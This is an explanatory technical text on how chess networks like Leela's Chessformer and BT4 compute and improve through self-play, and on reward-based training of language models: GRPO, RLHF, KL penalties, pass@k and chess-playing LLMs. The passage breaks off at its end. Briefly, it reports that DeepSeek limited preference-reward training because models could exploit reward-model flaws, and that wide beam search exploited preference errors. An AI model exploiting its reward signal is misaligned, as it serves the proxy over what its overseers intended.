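The Leela network that reached a rating of 2374 by playing its most probable move is a Chessformer, a transformer that Monroe and colleagues designed for chess. It was first trained only to imitate a search, and in 2026 another team trained it further on the results of its own games. We can therefore compare the network before and after training on reward, as with AlphaGo's first network. Researchers have also studied what networks of this family compute internally.

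A Chessformer treats each of the 64 squares as a token. The input for each square shows which piece stands there now and which stood there in the seven previous positions. In each layer, the squares exchange information, and a bias computed from the whole board links squares that a piece could move between. The network then scores each move using only the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. A second output gives the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss.

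The network learned from a fixed collection of games that an older Leela network had played against itself, searching 600 positions per move. Like AlphaZero's network, it learned to predict how often the search visited each move and the result of the game.

Such a predictor can do surprisingly well in a single pass. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* describes an endgame in which Leela seemed to be losing to Stockfish but drew by building a fortress, a defence that the stronger side cannot break. An early Chessformer gave a 92.8% probability to the only move that draws. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still scored the position as winning by seven pawns. The example is hand-picked, but it raises the question of how a network gets such positions right without searching.

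### Look-ahead inside the network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated whether an earlier Leela transformer recognises patterns in the current position or works out what happens next. The network had 15 layers and about 100 million parameters. They started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept the 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not.

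In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White mates with a rook on h4. If the network looks ahead, it should hold information about the rook move before choosing the knight move. The researchers tested this by *activation patching*:

1. They changed the board slightly, for example by adding or removing a piece, so that the network's preferred move changed but the weaker network's output hardly did.
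2. They ran the network on both boards.
3. They ran it on the original board again, but replaced its internal numbers for one square in one layer with those from the altered board.
4. They measured how far the winning move's probability fell.

In layer 10, replacing the numbers on the follow-up move's landing square (h4 in the example) was enough, on average, to lower a move's probability from 50% to 13%. Replacing those on the most influential of the 61 squares with no special role was enough to lower it only to about 37%.

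Jenner and colleagues also found that one part of layer 12 often passes this information from the follow-up's landing square to the first move's landing square. A single number controls how much it passes, out of about 1.5 million such numbers that the network computes for each position. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting that number to zero had an effect large enough to lower a probability from 50% to 18% or less.

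Finally, they trained a simple probe to read the square where the follow-up move lands from the network's internal numbers. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

Together, these tests are strong evidence that the network uses look-ahead in such puzzles. They provide little evidence about ordinary positions, because the team chose puzzles that seemed to require look-ahead. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply captures on the square where the first move landed, and the effects were weaker in the rest. The tests also follow only one line of play. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines, as a search does.

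### Winning moves lost in the last layer

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* studied the same network by reading move probabilities from every layer. To read a layer, the method switches off the later layers and sends that layer's output straight to the move output. Playing the top move from the second-to-last layer gives a rating of 1670, compared with 2268 for the complete network, so the last layer greatly improves play overall.

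In some puzzles, though, an earlier layer ranks the winning move first but the complete network does not. The paper calls these *forgotten puzzles* and found 8,648 of them using filters similar to Jenner and colleagues'. The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87% of them, and in 68% the network plays a quiet move instead. The network still seems to look ahead in these positions, since a probe could read the follow-up move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

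The researchers attribute the forgotten puzzles to a learned preference for safe play. They measured how strongly each layer favours moves that protect the king or reduce the opponent's threats, and found that late layers shift towards such moves. They then adjusted the numbers in a late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats. This raised the share solved in a general set of 10,000 puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%, and recovered 71.7% of the separate set of forgotten puzzles.

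This supports the explanation, but the test has a weakness. Most puzzle solutions are attacking moves, so a push towards attack should help even where the network had not found the solution earlier. With the push, the network also solved 34% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Some of the recovery may therefore come from a general bias towards attacking moves.

When the researchers ran the training search on forgotten puzzles, it gave the winning move 93.1% of its visits on average, so the training target did not cause the forgetting. The network failed to predict what the search would do, probably because such positions are rare in its training games.

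In 97% of forgotten puzzles, the network's own value output also rated the position after the winning move above the position after the move the network chose. A program that chose between the two moves by value would almost always have played the winning one, so the same network can evaluate a move correctly even when it fails to predict it.

### A mate in one at 28.8%

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines BT4, a larger and newer Leela network. The paper breaks BT4's computation into thousands of *features*, each of which responds to something on the board, such as an enemy knight or a square that a rook defends.

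In one position, White can checkmate immediately by capturing the h7 pawn with the queen. BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8%, and gave a pawn capture 35.8%. Removing White's g2 pawn, which seems to have nothing to do with the mate, raised the queen capture's probability to 91.7%. Leaving the pawn on the board but switching off the feature that detects it raised the probability to 90.6%. The researchers conclude that BT4 had given too much weight to defence.

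They also altered a feature so that Black's rook appeared to defend h7, and the probability of the queen capture fell to 9.3%. The probability therefore depended both on whether h7 is defended, which decides whether the mate works, and on a fact that should not matter. BT4 rarely fails on mates this short. It solved 99.6% of 20,000 mate-in-one puzzles.

Lin and colleagues also compared the features behind BT4's two most probable moves in each position. They listed the 100 most influential features for each move, and only about 7% of the features in the combined set were on both lists. BT4 seems to build support for rival moves largely separately, as one might expect, since its design scores each move from the two squares the piece moves between. This differs from working out the result of each move and comparing the results.

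### Self-play without search

Miłosz and colleagues argue that learning to imitate a search is poor preparation for playing without one. Visit counts from a search only approximate the best move for a player that cannot search. The training positions also come from games played with search, and a searchless player reaches different positions. The team therefore fine-tuned BT4, which matches the 2374-rated Chessformer in its published dimensions and puzzle score. BT4 played itself without search, and the only outside reward was the result of each game.

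A result arrives too late to show which moves were good, so the method estimates an *advantage* for each move:

A = (1 − value of the resulting position for the opponent) − value of the present position

Suppose the network values White's position at 0.60. White makes a move, and the network values the new position at 0.30 for Black, which is 0.70 for White. The advantage is 0.70 − 0.60 = +0.10, and training makes the move more probable. If the network instead values the new position at 0.45 for Black, which is 0.55 for White, the advantage is 0.55 − 0.60 = −0.05, and training makes the move less probable.

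Training also updates the value estimates. Each position's value moves towards the value of the next position, and the last position's value moves towards the actual result, so information about wins and losses gradually spreads back to earlier positions. As in AlphaZero's training, a good move can gain probability even in a lost game if the value estimates are right.

After fine-tuning, the program still runs the network once per position and plays the move with the highest probability. The value estimates affect the move probabilities during training but are not used to choose moves during a game.

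During self-play, the program samples its moves. In one version of the method, it chooses the most probable moves more often when the value output gives one result a high probability, so that decided games end quickly. The team also trained versions without this adjustment.

### The two directions of the KL penalty

Training on advantages can narrow a policy too far. It learns only about moves it tries, so a good move whose probability falls almost to zero may never get another chance. Miłosz and colleagues therefore added a penalty for dropping moves that the original network favoured. Leaving out the part that trains the values, the loss for a sampled move is:

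loss = −A × log(new probability of the move) + β × KL(original, new)

The weight β was 0.01 in the main runs. The KL divergence between the two policies depends on their order. The *forward* KL puts the original policy first, as in the penalty implicit in AlphaZero's selection rule. It averages log(original probability / new probability) over moves drawn from the original policy. The *reverse* KL swaps the two policies and averages over moves drawn from the new one. RLHF and RLVR usually use the reverse KL.

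To see the difference, suppose that the original policy favours moves A, B and C and almost rules out D. One new policy puts nearly everything on A, and another moves 30% to D:

| Policy | A | B | C | D | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 30% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Nearly everything on A | 99.97% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 2.78 | 0.51 |
| 30% moved to D | 42% | 21% | 7% | 30% | 0.35 | 1.46 |

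The forward penalty is much larger for the policy that drops B and C, and it would grow without limit as their probabilities approached zero. The reverse penalty for concentrating on A cannot exceed log(1/0.6), or about 0.51, but it is large for the policy that takes up D. So the forward penalty discourages dropping the original policy's options, and the reverse penalty discourages adding moves outside them. The forward penalty is small when the policy takes up D, but it doesn't encourage the policy to do so.

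### Puzzles and playing strength

The team gave each version the same 2,000 training steps. For comparison, they also trained one with no penalty and one with an *entropy bonus*, a common alternative that rewards a policy for spreading its probability over all legal moves, good or bad. A separate control trained for 2,000 steps on puzzle solutions and played no games. The self-play versions in this table used the adjusted sampling:

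| Version | 100,000 puzzles solved | Mate-in-four puzzles solved | Elo change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 93.9% | 77.2% | 0 |
| Self-play, no penalty | 94.1% | 79.2% | +10 |
| Self-play, entropy bonus | 94.9% | 81.6% | −6 |
| Self-play, reverse KL | 94.8% | 81.3% | +16 |
| Self-play, forward KL | 94.9% | 81.4% | +12 |
| Trained on puzzles only | 96.8% | not reported | −258 |

Self-play with the forward penalty clearly improved puzzle solving, but playing strength stayed about the same. The rating changes have margins of error of about 8 points, which understate the uncertainty because the team trained each version only once and chose the best settings from many. The highest-rated version, which used the forward penalty with ordinary sampling, gained 17 points and scored 52% in 1,000 games against the original.

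The puzzle-trained control solved the most puzzles but scored only 22% against the original network. Unlike most positions in a game, a puzzle position has a winning move. Miłosz and colleagues attribute the loss of strength to training on a fixed set of positions instead of those that arise in the network's own play. The control also learned from solutions rather than rewards, so the result does not separate the effect of the positions from that of the training signal. Still, it shows that a network can solve more puzzles and play much worse, which is a reason for caution when comparing chess networks by their puzzle scores.

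The penalty had a larger effect on the variety of play. There are 197,281 legal sequences of four half-moves from the starting position. With the adjusted sampling, about 15,000 of them made up 95% of the original network's play. After self-play, that number fell to about 1,400 with the forward penalty and about 700 with the reverse penalty. Without a penalty, a single opening line made up 99.9% of play.

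That collapse hardly shows in the ratings, because the rating games began from varied openings and each program played its most probable move. It matters more for further training, which can reward only moves that the policy still samples. In mate-in-five puzzles, the original network had a typical chance of 16% of sampling the whole solution. That chance was 17% after training with the forward penalty, 13% with the reverse penalty and 1% with no penalty. The forward and reverse penalties produced about equally strong networks, but they preserved different options.

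### Which moves the reward recovered

The puzzle set contained 6,840 positions in which the original network chose a wrong move. Whether self-play with the forward penalty corrected the choice depended heavily on the probability that the original network had given the solution:

| Original probability of the solution | Positions | Corrected after self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 390 | 0 |
| 5% to 15% | 1,345 | about 4% |
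| 15% to 30% | 2,897 | about 21% |
| Above 30% | 2,208 | about 41% |

The original network ranked the solution second in 71% of the puzzles it failed. Self-play corrected 29% of these failures, compared with 11% where the solution ranked third and none where it ranked sixth or lower. In the corrected positions, the wrong move had typically led the solution by 6.5 percentage points. Self-play also introduced new errors, mostly where two moves had been close. After self-play, the network solved 1,405 puzzles it had previously failed, but got 383 wrong that it had solved before.

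The near misses fit the earlier finding that the last layer can push a winning move out of first place. Miłosz and colleagues conjecture that training on reward undoes this, but they did not examine the layers of the fine-tuned network. The evidence that the last layer demotes winning moves also comes mainly from the smaller network.

The network's value output already contained part of what the policy learned. The team illustrates six positions where training corrected the network's move, and in five of them the original value output clearly preferred the solution over the move the network had played. In one, it rated a queen sacrifice as a certain win while the policy ranked it third. Once self-play tried such a move, the advantage would immediately favour it.

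Choosing by value uses more of this information without further training, but it takes more computation per move. Monroe and colleagues' Chessformer solved 93.5% of the 10,000 puzzles that Ruoss and colleagues used when it played its most probable move, and 97.2% when it chose by value. Fine-tuning with the forward penalty raised BT4's score on the same puzzles from 93.5% to 94.7%.

In this experiment, training on reward mostly re-ranked moves that the predictor already favoured. The set-up made this likely, because the network began as one of the strongest searchless players and already ranked the right move near the top in most positions. Training covered about two million moves, or roughly 10,000 games, whereas AlphaZero trained on 44 million games. In so short a run, the network would rarely play a move with a probability of 2%, however good the move was. The analysis of corrected positions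 also covered only the two versions with a KL penalty, which penalises the new policy for moving away from the original.

A longer run might recover moves to which the original network gave almost no probability, and a weaker starting network would leave more of them to find. Nobody has tried either with this method. AlphaZero started from random weights and learned nearly all its move preferences through self-play, so training on results can do far more than reorder the moves a good predictor already ranks highly. But AlphaZero used search to find moves its network had rated as unlikely, whereas Miłosz and colleagues' network could find them only through its own sampling.

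## Language models trained by reward and what decides their next token

A language model starts reinforcement learning in much the same state as the Leela network that Miłosz and colleagues fine-tuned. It already predicts well, it chooses without search, and training can reward only the outputs it samples.

Pretraining and reinforcement learning both work by changing the probability of a token given the text before it. Written as quantities to increase, the two rules look almost the same:

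pretraining: Σ log p(token that came next in existing text)

reinforcement learning: Σ A × log p(token that the model wrote)

Both sums run over every position in the text. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes the first rule as finding the parameters that make the training text most probable. The second is a *policy gradient* rule, like the one that trained AlphaGo's copy on wins. A, the advantage, is how much better the whole answer scored than expected.

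Pretraining weights every token equally, while reinforcement learning gives tokens in a bad answer a negative weight. *Rejection fine-tuning* lies between the two. The model answers a set of questions, and the training procedure discards the wrong answers and trains the model on the rest by ordinary next-token prediction, as in pretraining. The procedure uses reward only to select which answers the model learns from.

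### One step of GRPO

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to each question, and an automatic check scores them. The advantage of each answer is:

A = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model writes four answers to a mathematics problem, and only the first and last are correct. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5:

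| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | +1 |

Training raises the probability of the tokens in answers 1 and 4 and lowers it for those in answers 2 and 3. GRPO doesn't identify which step made an answer right, so if answer 1 contains a slip that the model corrects two lines later, training reinforces the slip too. Comparing answers within the group reduces this problem. If all four answers share an opening phrase, the two increases and two decreases in its probability roughly cancel, while a method that appears only in the two correct answers gets two increases.

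If only one answer had been correct, its advantage would have been +1.73 and the others' −0.58 each, so a correct answer counts for more when it is rare. If all four had been wrong, their rewards would have been equal. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) points out that a group without a correct answer gives no useful learning signal.

An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to estimate the value of the text so far, and calculates advantages from those estimates. This is closer to how Leela's network learned from self-play. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, so it doesn't need a value network. Both methods limit how far one update can move the policy.

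DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1-Zero directly from a pretrained model. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. The model's first-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for US high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### Rewards from preferences and from checks

The reward model in RLHF learns from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, give the standard formula, in which r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two answers:

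P(people prefer answer 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred. Only the difference between the scores matters, as in Tesauro's comparison training for backgammon. But Tesauro's program used the learned scores to choose its moves, while RLHF uses them to train a policy, which then writes answers without using the scores.

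*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that RLVR has the same objective but replaces the reward model with a check. For R1-Zero, the check compared a final mathematical answer with the known solution or ran a program against test cases. Such a check is closer to the result of a chess game, since it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer.

DeepSeek trained the full R1 with both checks for reasoning tasks and reward models for helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness reward model learned from 66,000 pairs of responses, with another DeepSeek model rather than people supplying the preferences. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the team used preference rewards only for the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead the model to exploit their flaws.

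### The best policy under a KL penalty

RLHF and many versions of RLVR subtract a KL penalty from the reward. For a single choice with old probabilities P and rewards r, the aim is to find the new probabilities y that maximise:

Σ y(a) r(a) − β × KL(y, P)

Here KL(y, P) is the reverse KL, Σ y(a) log(y(a)/P(a)), and β is the weight of the penalty. To find the best y, define a candidate y*:

y*(a) = P(a) × exp(r(a)/β) / Z

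Z is the sum of P(a) × exp(r(a)/β) over all the choices, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(a) = β log(y*(a)/P(a)) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective turns it into:

β log Z − β × KL(y, y*)

The first term doesn't depend on y, and the second is smallest when y equals y*. The best new policy is therefore the old one with each probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and the results rescaled to sum to 1.

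In the invented position with moves A, B and C, the experts' frequencies can serve as P and the expected results as rewards:

| β | A | B | C | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.49 |
| 1 | 57.5% | 30.2% | 12.3% | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 25.9% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 0.59 |
| 0.03 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 99.5% | 0.70 |

With a large β, the policy stays close to the predictor of expert moves. As β approaches zero, the policy almost always plays the move with the best expected result, as the evaluator does. At β = 0.1, it falls between the two. It is still more likely to play A than B, even though A has the worse expected result, because experts play A twice as often.

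In RLVR, each choice is a whole answer with a reward of 1 or 0, and the formula multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β). With β = 0.1, if the old model solved a problem in 1% of attempts, the best new policy would solve it in 99.6%. But a problem the old model had no chance of solving would stay unsolved, because multiplying odds of zero still gives zero.

At the exact optimum, the new model would solve every problem at least as often as the old one. Real training falls short because it samples a limited number of answers and one set of weights has to handle every problem. DeepSeek's penalty was weak, with a coefficient of 0.001, and the team replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps, so R1-Zero could move far from the pretrained model over a long run.

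### Log-ratios as advantages

Comparing the new policy with the old one reveals how good each move is. At the optimum, the formula rearranges to:

β × log(new probability / old probability) = r(a) − β log Z

For β = 0.1, β log Z is about 0.534. This is a *soft value* for the position, between the old policy's average of 0.49 and the best move's 0.70. The left-hand side is −0.084 for A, −0.034 for B and +0.166 for C, which is exactly each move's expected result minus 0.534. Someone with only the two sets of probabilities could therefore recover each move's advantage.

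Rafailov and colleagues showed that the same holds for every token in an answer:

β × log(new / old) = reward for the token + value of the text after it − value of the text before it

The reward usually arrives only at the end of the response. Before that, a token is more probable under the new policy than under the old one if and only if it raises the soft value.

They looked for this pattern in a model trained with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer, then changed the salary to $250,000 and the job to a management position. The log-ratios changed clearly for the tokens in the two errors and hardly at all for the rest, although training had compared only whole answers. This was one hand-picked example, and the team called for larger tests.

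Any language model's token scores are the optimal action-values for some reward, even if the model has only been pretrained. Being able to read the scores as values therefore doesn't show whether a model chooses tokens by value or by prediction. It matters which reward the scores correspond to, and for a pretrained model it may not be one anyone would want to maximise.

### Look-ahead without a search

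*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) extended this connection. An *energy-based model* gives each whole answer a score R and makes the answer's probability proportional to exp(R). The best policy under a KL penalty is an energy-based model whose score combines the reward with the answer's log-probability under the old policy.

To write the same answers one token at a time, a model needs token scores that take the rest of the answer into account. Suppose that there are only four possible answers, each two tokens long:

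| First token | Scores of its two possible answers | Sum of exp(score) | Probability of the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 2 and −2 | 7.52 | 46% |
| G | 1.5 and 1.5 | 8.96 | 54% |

The best single answer starts with F, but a model that samples correctly starts with G more often, because F can also lead to a very bad answer. In general, a token's score must equal its immediate reward plus the soft value of the resulting text. Blondel and colleagues proved that every energy-based model has an exact next-token equivalent of this kind, and that ordinary next-token training has the same optimum as training the energy-based model directly.

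So a system that generates one token at a time is not necessarily short-sighted. The proof assumes that the network can represent any function and that training finds the best one. In practice, the network must estimate the value of all possible continuations from the earlier text alone, and the time needed to calculate that value exactly grows exponentially with the length of the answer. The experiments used tiny models for which exact calculation was possible.

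Experiments like those on Leela's network can test whether a large model looks ahead. The blog post *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* cites one by Anthropic, which found that a model writing a rhyming poem represented possible rhyme words before it reached the end of the line. When the researchers altered such representations, the model's output changed. This is evidence that a model can plan while it writes one token at a time, but it doesn't show whether pretraining or later training taught it to.

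### Choosing a token at run time

To write an answer, a language model normally runs its network once for each token and either samples from the resulting probabilities or takes the most probable token. It doesn't calculate an advantage for each candidate or compare the new policy with the old one. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues write that the drawback of committing to one token at each step is that the model cannot explore several continuations first.

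A reasoning model such as R1 partly makes up for this by first writing a long chain of thought, in which it can try an approach, check it and start again. On problems from 2024 mathematics contests, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning, with fewer than 7,000 for simple problems and more than 18,000 for the hardest. Like a search, this lets the model consider alternatives before it answers, but it writes them one after another in a single text, and no separate program records visits or backs up values.

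Users can add a selection step after the model has produced its answers. Taking the most common final answer from many attempts raised R1's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 79.8% to 86.7%. At least one of 64 attempts was right on 90.0% of the problems, so a perfect method of choosing among finished answers would have raised accuracy slightly more.

### Why DeepSeek set tree search aside

DeepSeek also tried to copy AlphaZero more closely. The team had the model divide its answers into steps, used Monte Carlo tree search with a value model to find good answers, and trained both models on the results. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this did not scale, for two reasons. Text allows far more continuations than chess, and when the team capped the number explored from each point, the search could get stuck on mediocre answers. The search also depended on the value model, which was hard to train to judge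 unfinished reasoning accurately. AlphaZero improved because its search and its value estimates improved each other, a cycle DeepSeek could not reproduce.

The team had similar trouble with *process reward models*, which score each step of an answer. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and intermediate steps are hard to check for correctness. The paper does not treat these failed attempts as evidence that the methods cannot work, and it says that tree search can still improve answers at run time with a good value model.

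Other researchers have added value estimates to language models in several ways. *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (2024) defines the value of a step as the probability of reaching the correct final answer. If a model correctly finishes a half-written solution in seven of ten attempts, the value is about 0.7. *Q-SFT* (2024) notes that learning values usually requires adding an output to the network and training its weights from scratch. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) examines a more direct approach, which trains the model's own token scores to match action-values. Its models find paths through a network of points, with a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for jumping between unconnected points. If a model trained this way always took the highest-scoring token, it would be a move evaluator in the full sense.

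Rafailov and colleagues proved that when a policy is optimal under a KL penalty, searching for its most probable continuation is equivalent to a search guided by the reward and the value function. They tested this with beam search, which extends several partial answers at once and keeps the most probable. On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, keeping five partial answers instead of one raised the model's win rate by 10 to 15%. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate, probably because the search was exploiting errors in what the model had learned about people's preferences.

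### Better odds or new abilities

McGoldrick argues that RLVR lets a model "explore and learn from ideas never seen in its training data". A reader who commented on *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* took the opposing view that people who use the phrase "next token prediction" know about reinforcement learning but think a model's strengths and weaknesses still follow the text it was pretrained on. Experiments can test part of this disagreement, namely whether RLVR adds abilities or only makes a model use its existing ones more reliably.

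The usual measure is *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Pass@k with a large k therefore includes problems the model solves only occasionally, while pass@1 measures how reliably it solves problems.

Reinforcement learning can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose that before training, a model solves one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 1%. After training, it solves the first in 95% of attempts and never solves the second. Averaged over the two problems, pass@1 rises from 25.5% to 47.5%, but pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%.

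Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k increased. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version at k = 128. In one of the team's own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

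Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores, since faulty reasoning can still produce the right number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The pattern was the same on programming problems, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

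Less varied sampling explained only part of the loss. When the team raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, the trained model still solved fewer problems at large k. Adding a KL penalty of 0.001 made pass@128 much worse. Since the exactly optimal policy under a KL penalty would never solve a problem less often than the old policy, these losses come from imperfect training rather than from rewarding correct answers.

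By contrast, a model trained on worked solutions from R1, a stronger model, beat its base model at every k. *DeepSeek-R1* similarly reports that, on single attempts at the 2024 AIME, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and 72.6% when trained to imitate R1 instead. Imitating a strong enough model can therefore improve a model more than reinforcement learning does.

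Later tests mostly agree that RLVR improves the odds more than the range, though the range does change:

| Test | Pass@1, before and after RLVR | Problems solved with many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, training problems | 26.1% to 42.5% | Fell at k = 256 |
| *What Broke & Why* | not reported | 20 of 30 to 19 of 30 at k = 64 |
| *Flat-RLVR*, standard GRPO | rose | Lost 6.3%, gained 5.4% |
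| Bangera and Gupta | 58.0% to 61.3% | 94.5% to 96.9% at k = 256 |

*What Broke & Why* (2026) is a practitioner's account of a team that cancelled a longer training run because of this result. Thirty problems are too few to distinguish 19 from 20, and the account does not settle whether longer training with a wider range of tasks would do better. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), some problems were newly solved and others were no longer solved, and a modified training method lost only 2.8% while gaining 6.3%. The narrowing is therefore not a fixed consequence of training on reward.

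Bangera and Gupta (2026) also conclude, in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, that RLVR only brings out existing ability. Their evidence is that linear probes on the model's internal numbers detected planted reasoning errors about equally well throughout training. But a model could learn a new method without getting better at representing errors, and in this study the number of problems solved within 256 attempts went up. The results show that the base model could already solve most of the problems, but they don't establish where the 2.4-point increase came from.

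### A few decisive tokens

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked which tokens account for the gain. They compared a 4-billion-parameter base model with the same model after GRPO on 120 AIME problems. At each position, they sampled the next token from the base model if both models had the same most probable token, and otherwise used the trained model's choice.

The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but this recovered 90.5% of the improvement:

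| Method | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to start with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Base model's own top token wherever the two disagree, after the same start | 14.7% |
| Trained model's top token wherever the two disagree | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

About a third of the gain came from the opening word. The trained model almost always starts with "Alright", which probably leads the base model into a more careful style of answer. Most of the rest came from later choices. These few tokens also changed the text that followed, since the mixed answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's and almost as long as the trained model's.

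The mixture solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, while the trained model solved 61.4%. Adopting only the decisive choices thus kept some of the variety that training had removed, although running two models for every token takes more computation.

Power sampling tests whether the base model already gives good answers the highest probability. It raises the probability of each whole answer to a power, such as 4, and rescales. Low temperature does this one token at a time, so it can favor a likely first token that leads only to unlikely continuations. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) reports that, on single attempts, power sampling from a base model without further training matched and sometimes beat a model trained by reinforcement learning. *Power-SMC* (2026) made the method 7 to 40 times faster.

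Zhang, Lu and colleagues could not reproduce such a large effect. On MATH-500, a set of easier problems, power sampling raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while GRPO raised it to 84.4%. On AIME problems, power sampling was no better overall than always taking the most probable token. The limit of 8,192 tokens may partly explain the failure, because more of the answers ended in repetition or without a result. Still, in these tests, training by reward did more than concentrate probability on the answers that were already most probable under the base model.

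### Strategies that the base model almost never used

The clearest evidence for new abilities comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe's *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). They built an artificial language so they would know everything the model saw in pretraining. Its rules replace a letter with a string, or a string with a letter. For example, "ae" can become "c", and "bc" can become "a". The model first learned to apply these rules one at a time. It then had to reduce a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens, and earned a reward if its steps had the right format and the final letter was correct.

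Solutions to the harder problems don't fit within 256 tokens if the model applies one rule at a time. It needs shortcuts, such as turning "bae" directly into "a", which never appeared in pretraining. The base model solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After GRPO, the model could solve such problems reliably within 16 attempts, although its training had included only the three easier groups.

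The reward didn't check whether each step was valid, so the model could have been rewarded for answers with invalid steps. The researchers classified every step and found that GRPO increasingly produced valid shortcuts and reused them. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but then levelled off, because it copies everything in a successful answer, including invalid steps, while the negative weights in GRPO's policy gradient rule also lower the probability of steps that are common in failed answers.

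The shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 training steps and outnumbered single-rule steps only after about 12,500, so a shorter run would have shown mainly better use of the old rules. A pretrained language model, Qwen3-4B, gave a similar result on simplifying logic circuits. After training with GRPO, it could solve problems in 16 attempts that it had rarely solved in 1,024 attempts before.

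These are new combinations of known steps, in tasks designed to reward them. Other studies suggest that models can learn to combine steps for some problems but not others. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which the second needs the answer to the first. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 69.4% on chains of three problems, compared with 40.3% after training on ordinary problems. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Park, Kaur and Arora used a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Their models learned to handle more numbers and unfamiliar forms of solution, but some deeply nested forms remained difficult. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning strengthened individual mathematical skills, but accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy.

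Both sides' results fit the rule that reward reinforces only what the model samples. In the artificial language, easier problems gave the model a chance to discover a shortcut, and once it used the shortcut often, it could start to solve harder problems. A solution that the base model would almost never produce can become likely through a series of smaller changes. Training that lacks intermediate problems or stops too early mostly makes the solutions that the model already finds more likely, as in Leela's short self-play run.

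*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) pursues this idea by arranging what the model practises. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) instead trains one copy of the model to try unusual solutions, then passes a selection of them to a second copy that is never rewarded for novelty. When a single model received both rewards, it lost some of its earlier abilities.

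## Language models trained to play chess

Researchers can use chess to try both prediction and reward on the same language model. The model can learn good moves from text, and an engine can then grade any move the model tries, including moves that are only slightly worse than the best. Several teams have done this since 2024. In some of their systems, estimates of how moves will turn out are available only during training, while in others the model writes them out or reads them from a second network.

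### Rewards from a value network

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. The training set had 19,200 positions from Lichess puzzles. Each prompt gave the position and the legal moves, and the model had to write its reasoning before naming a move.

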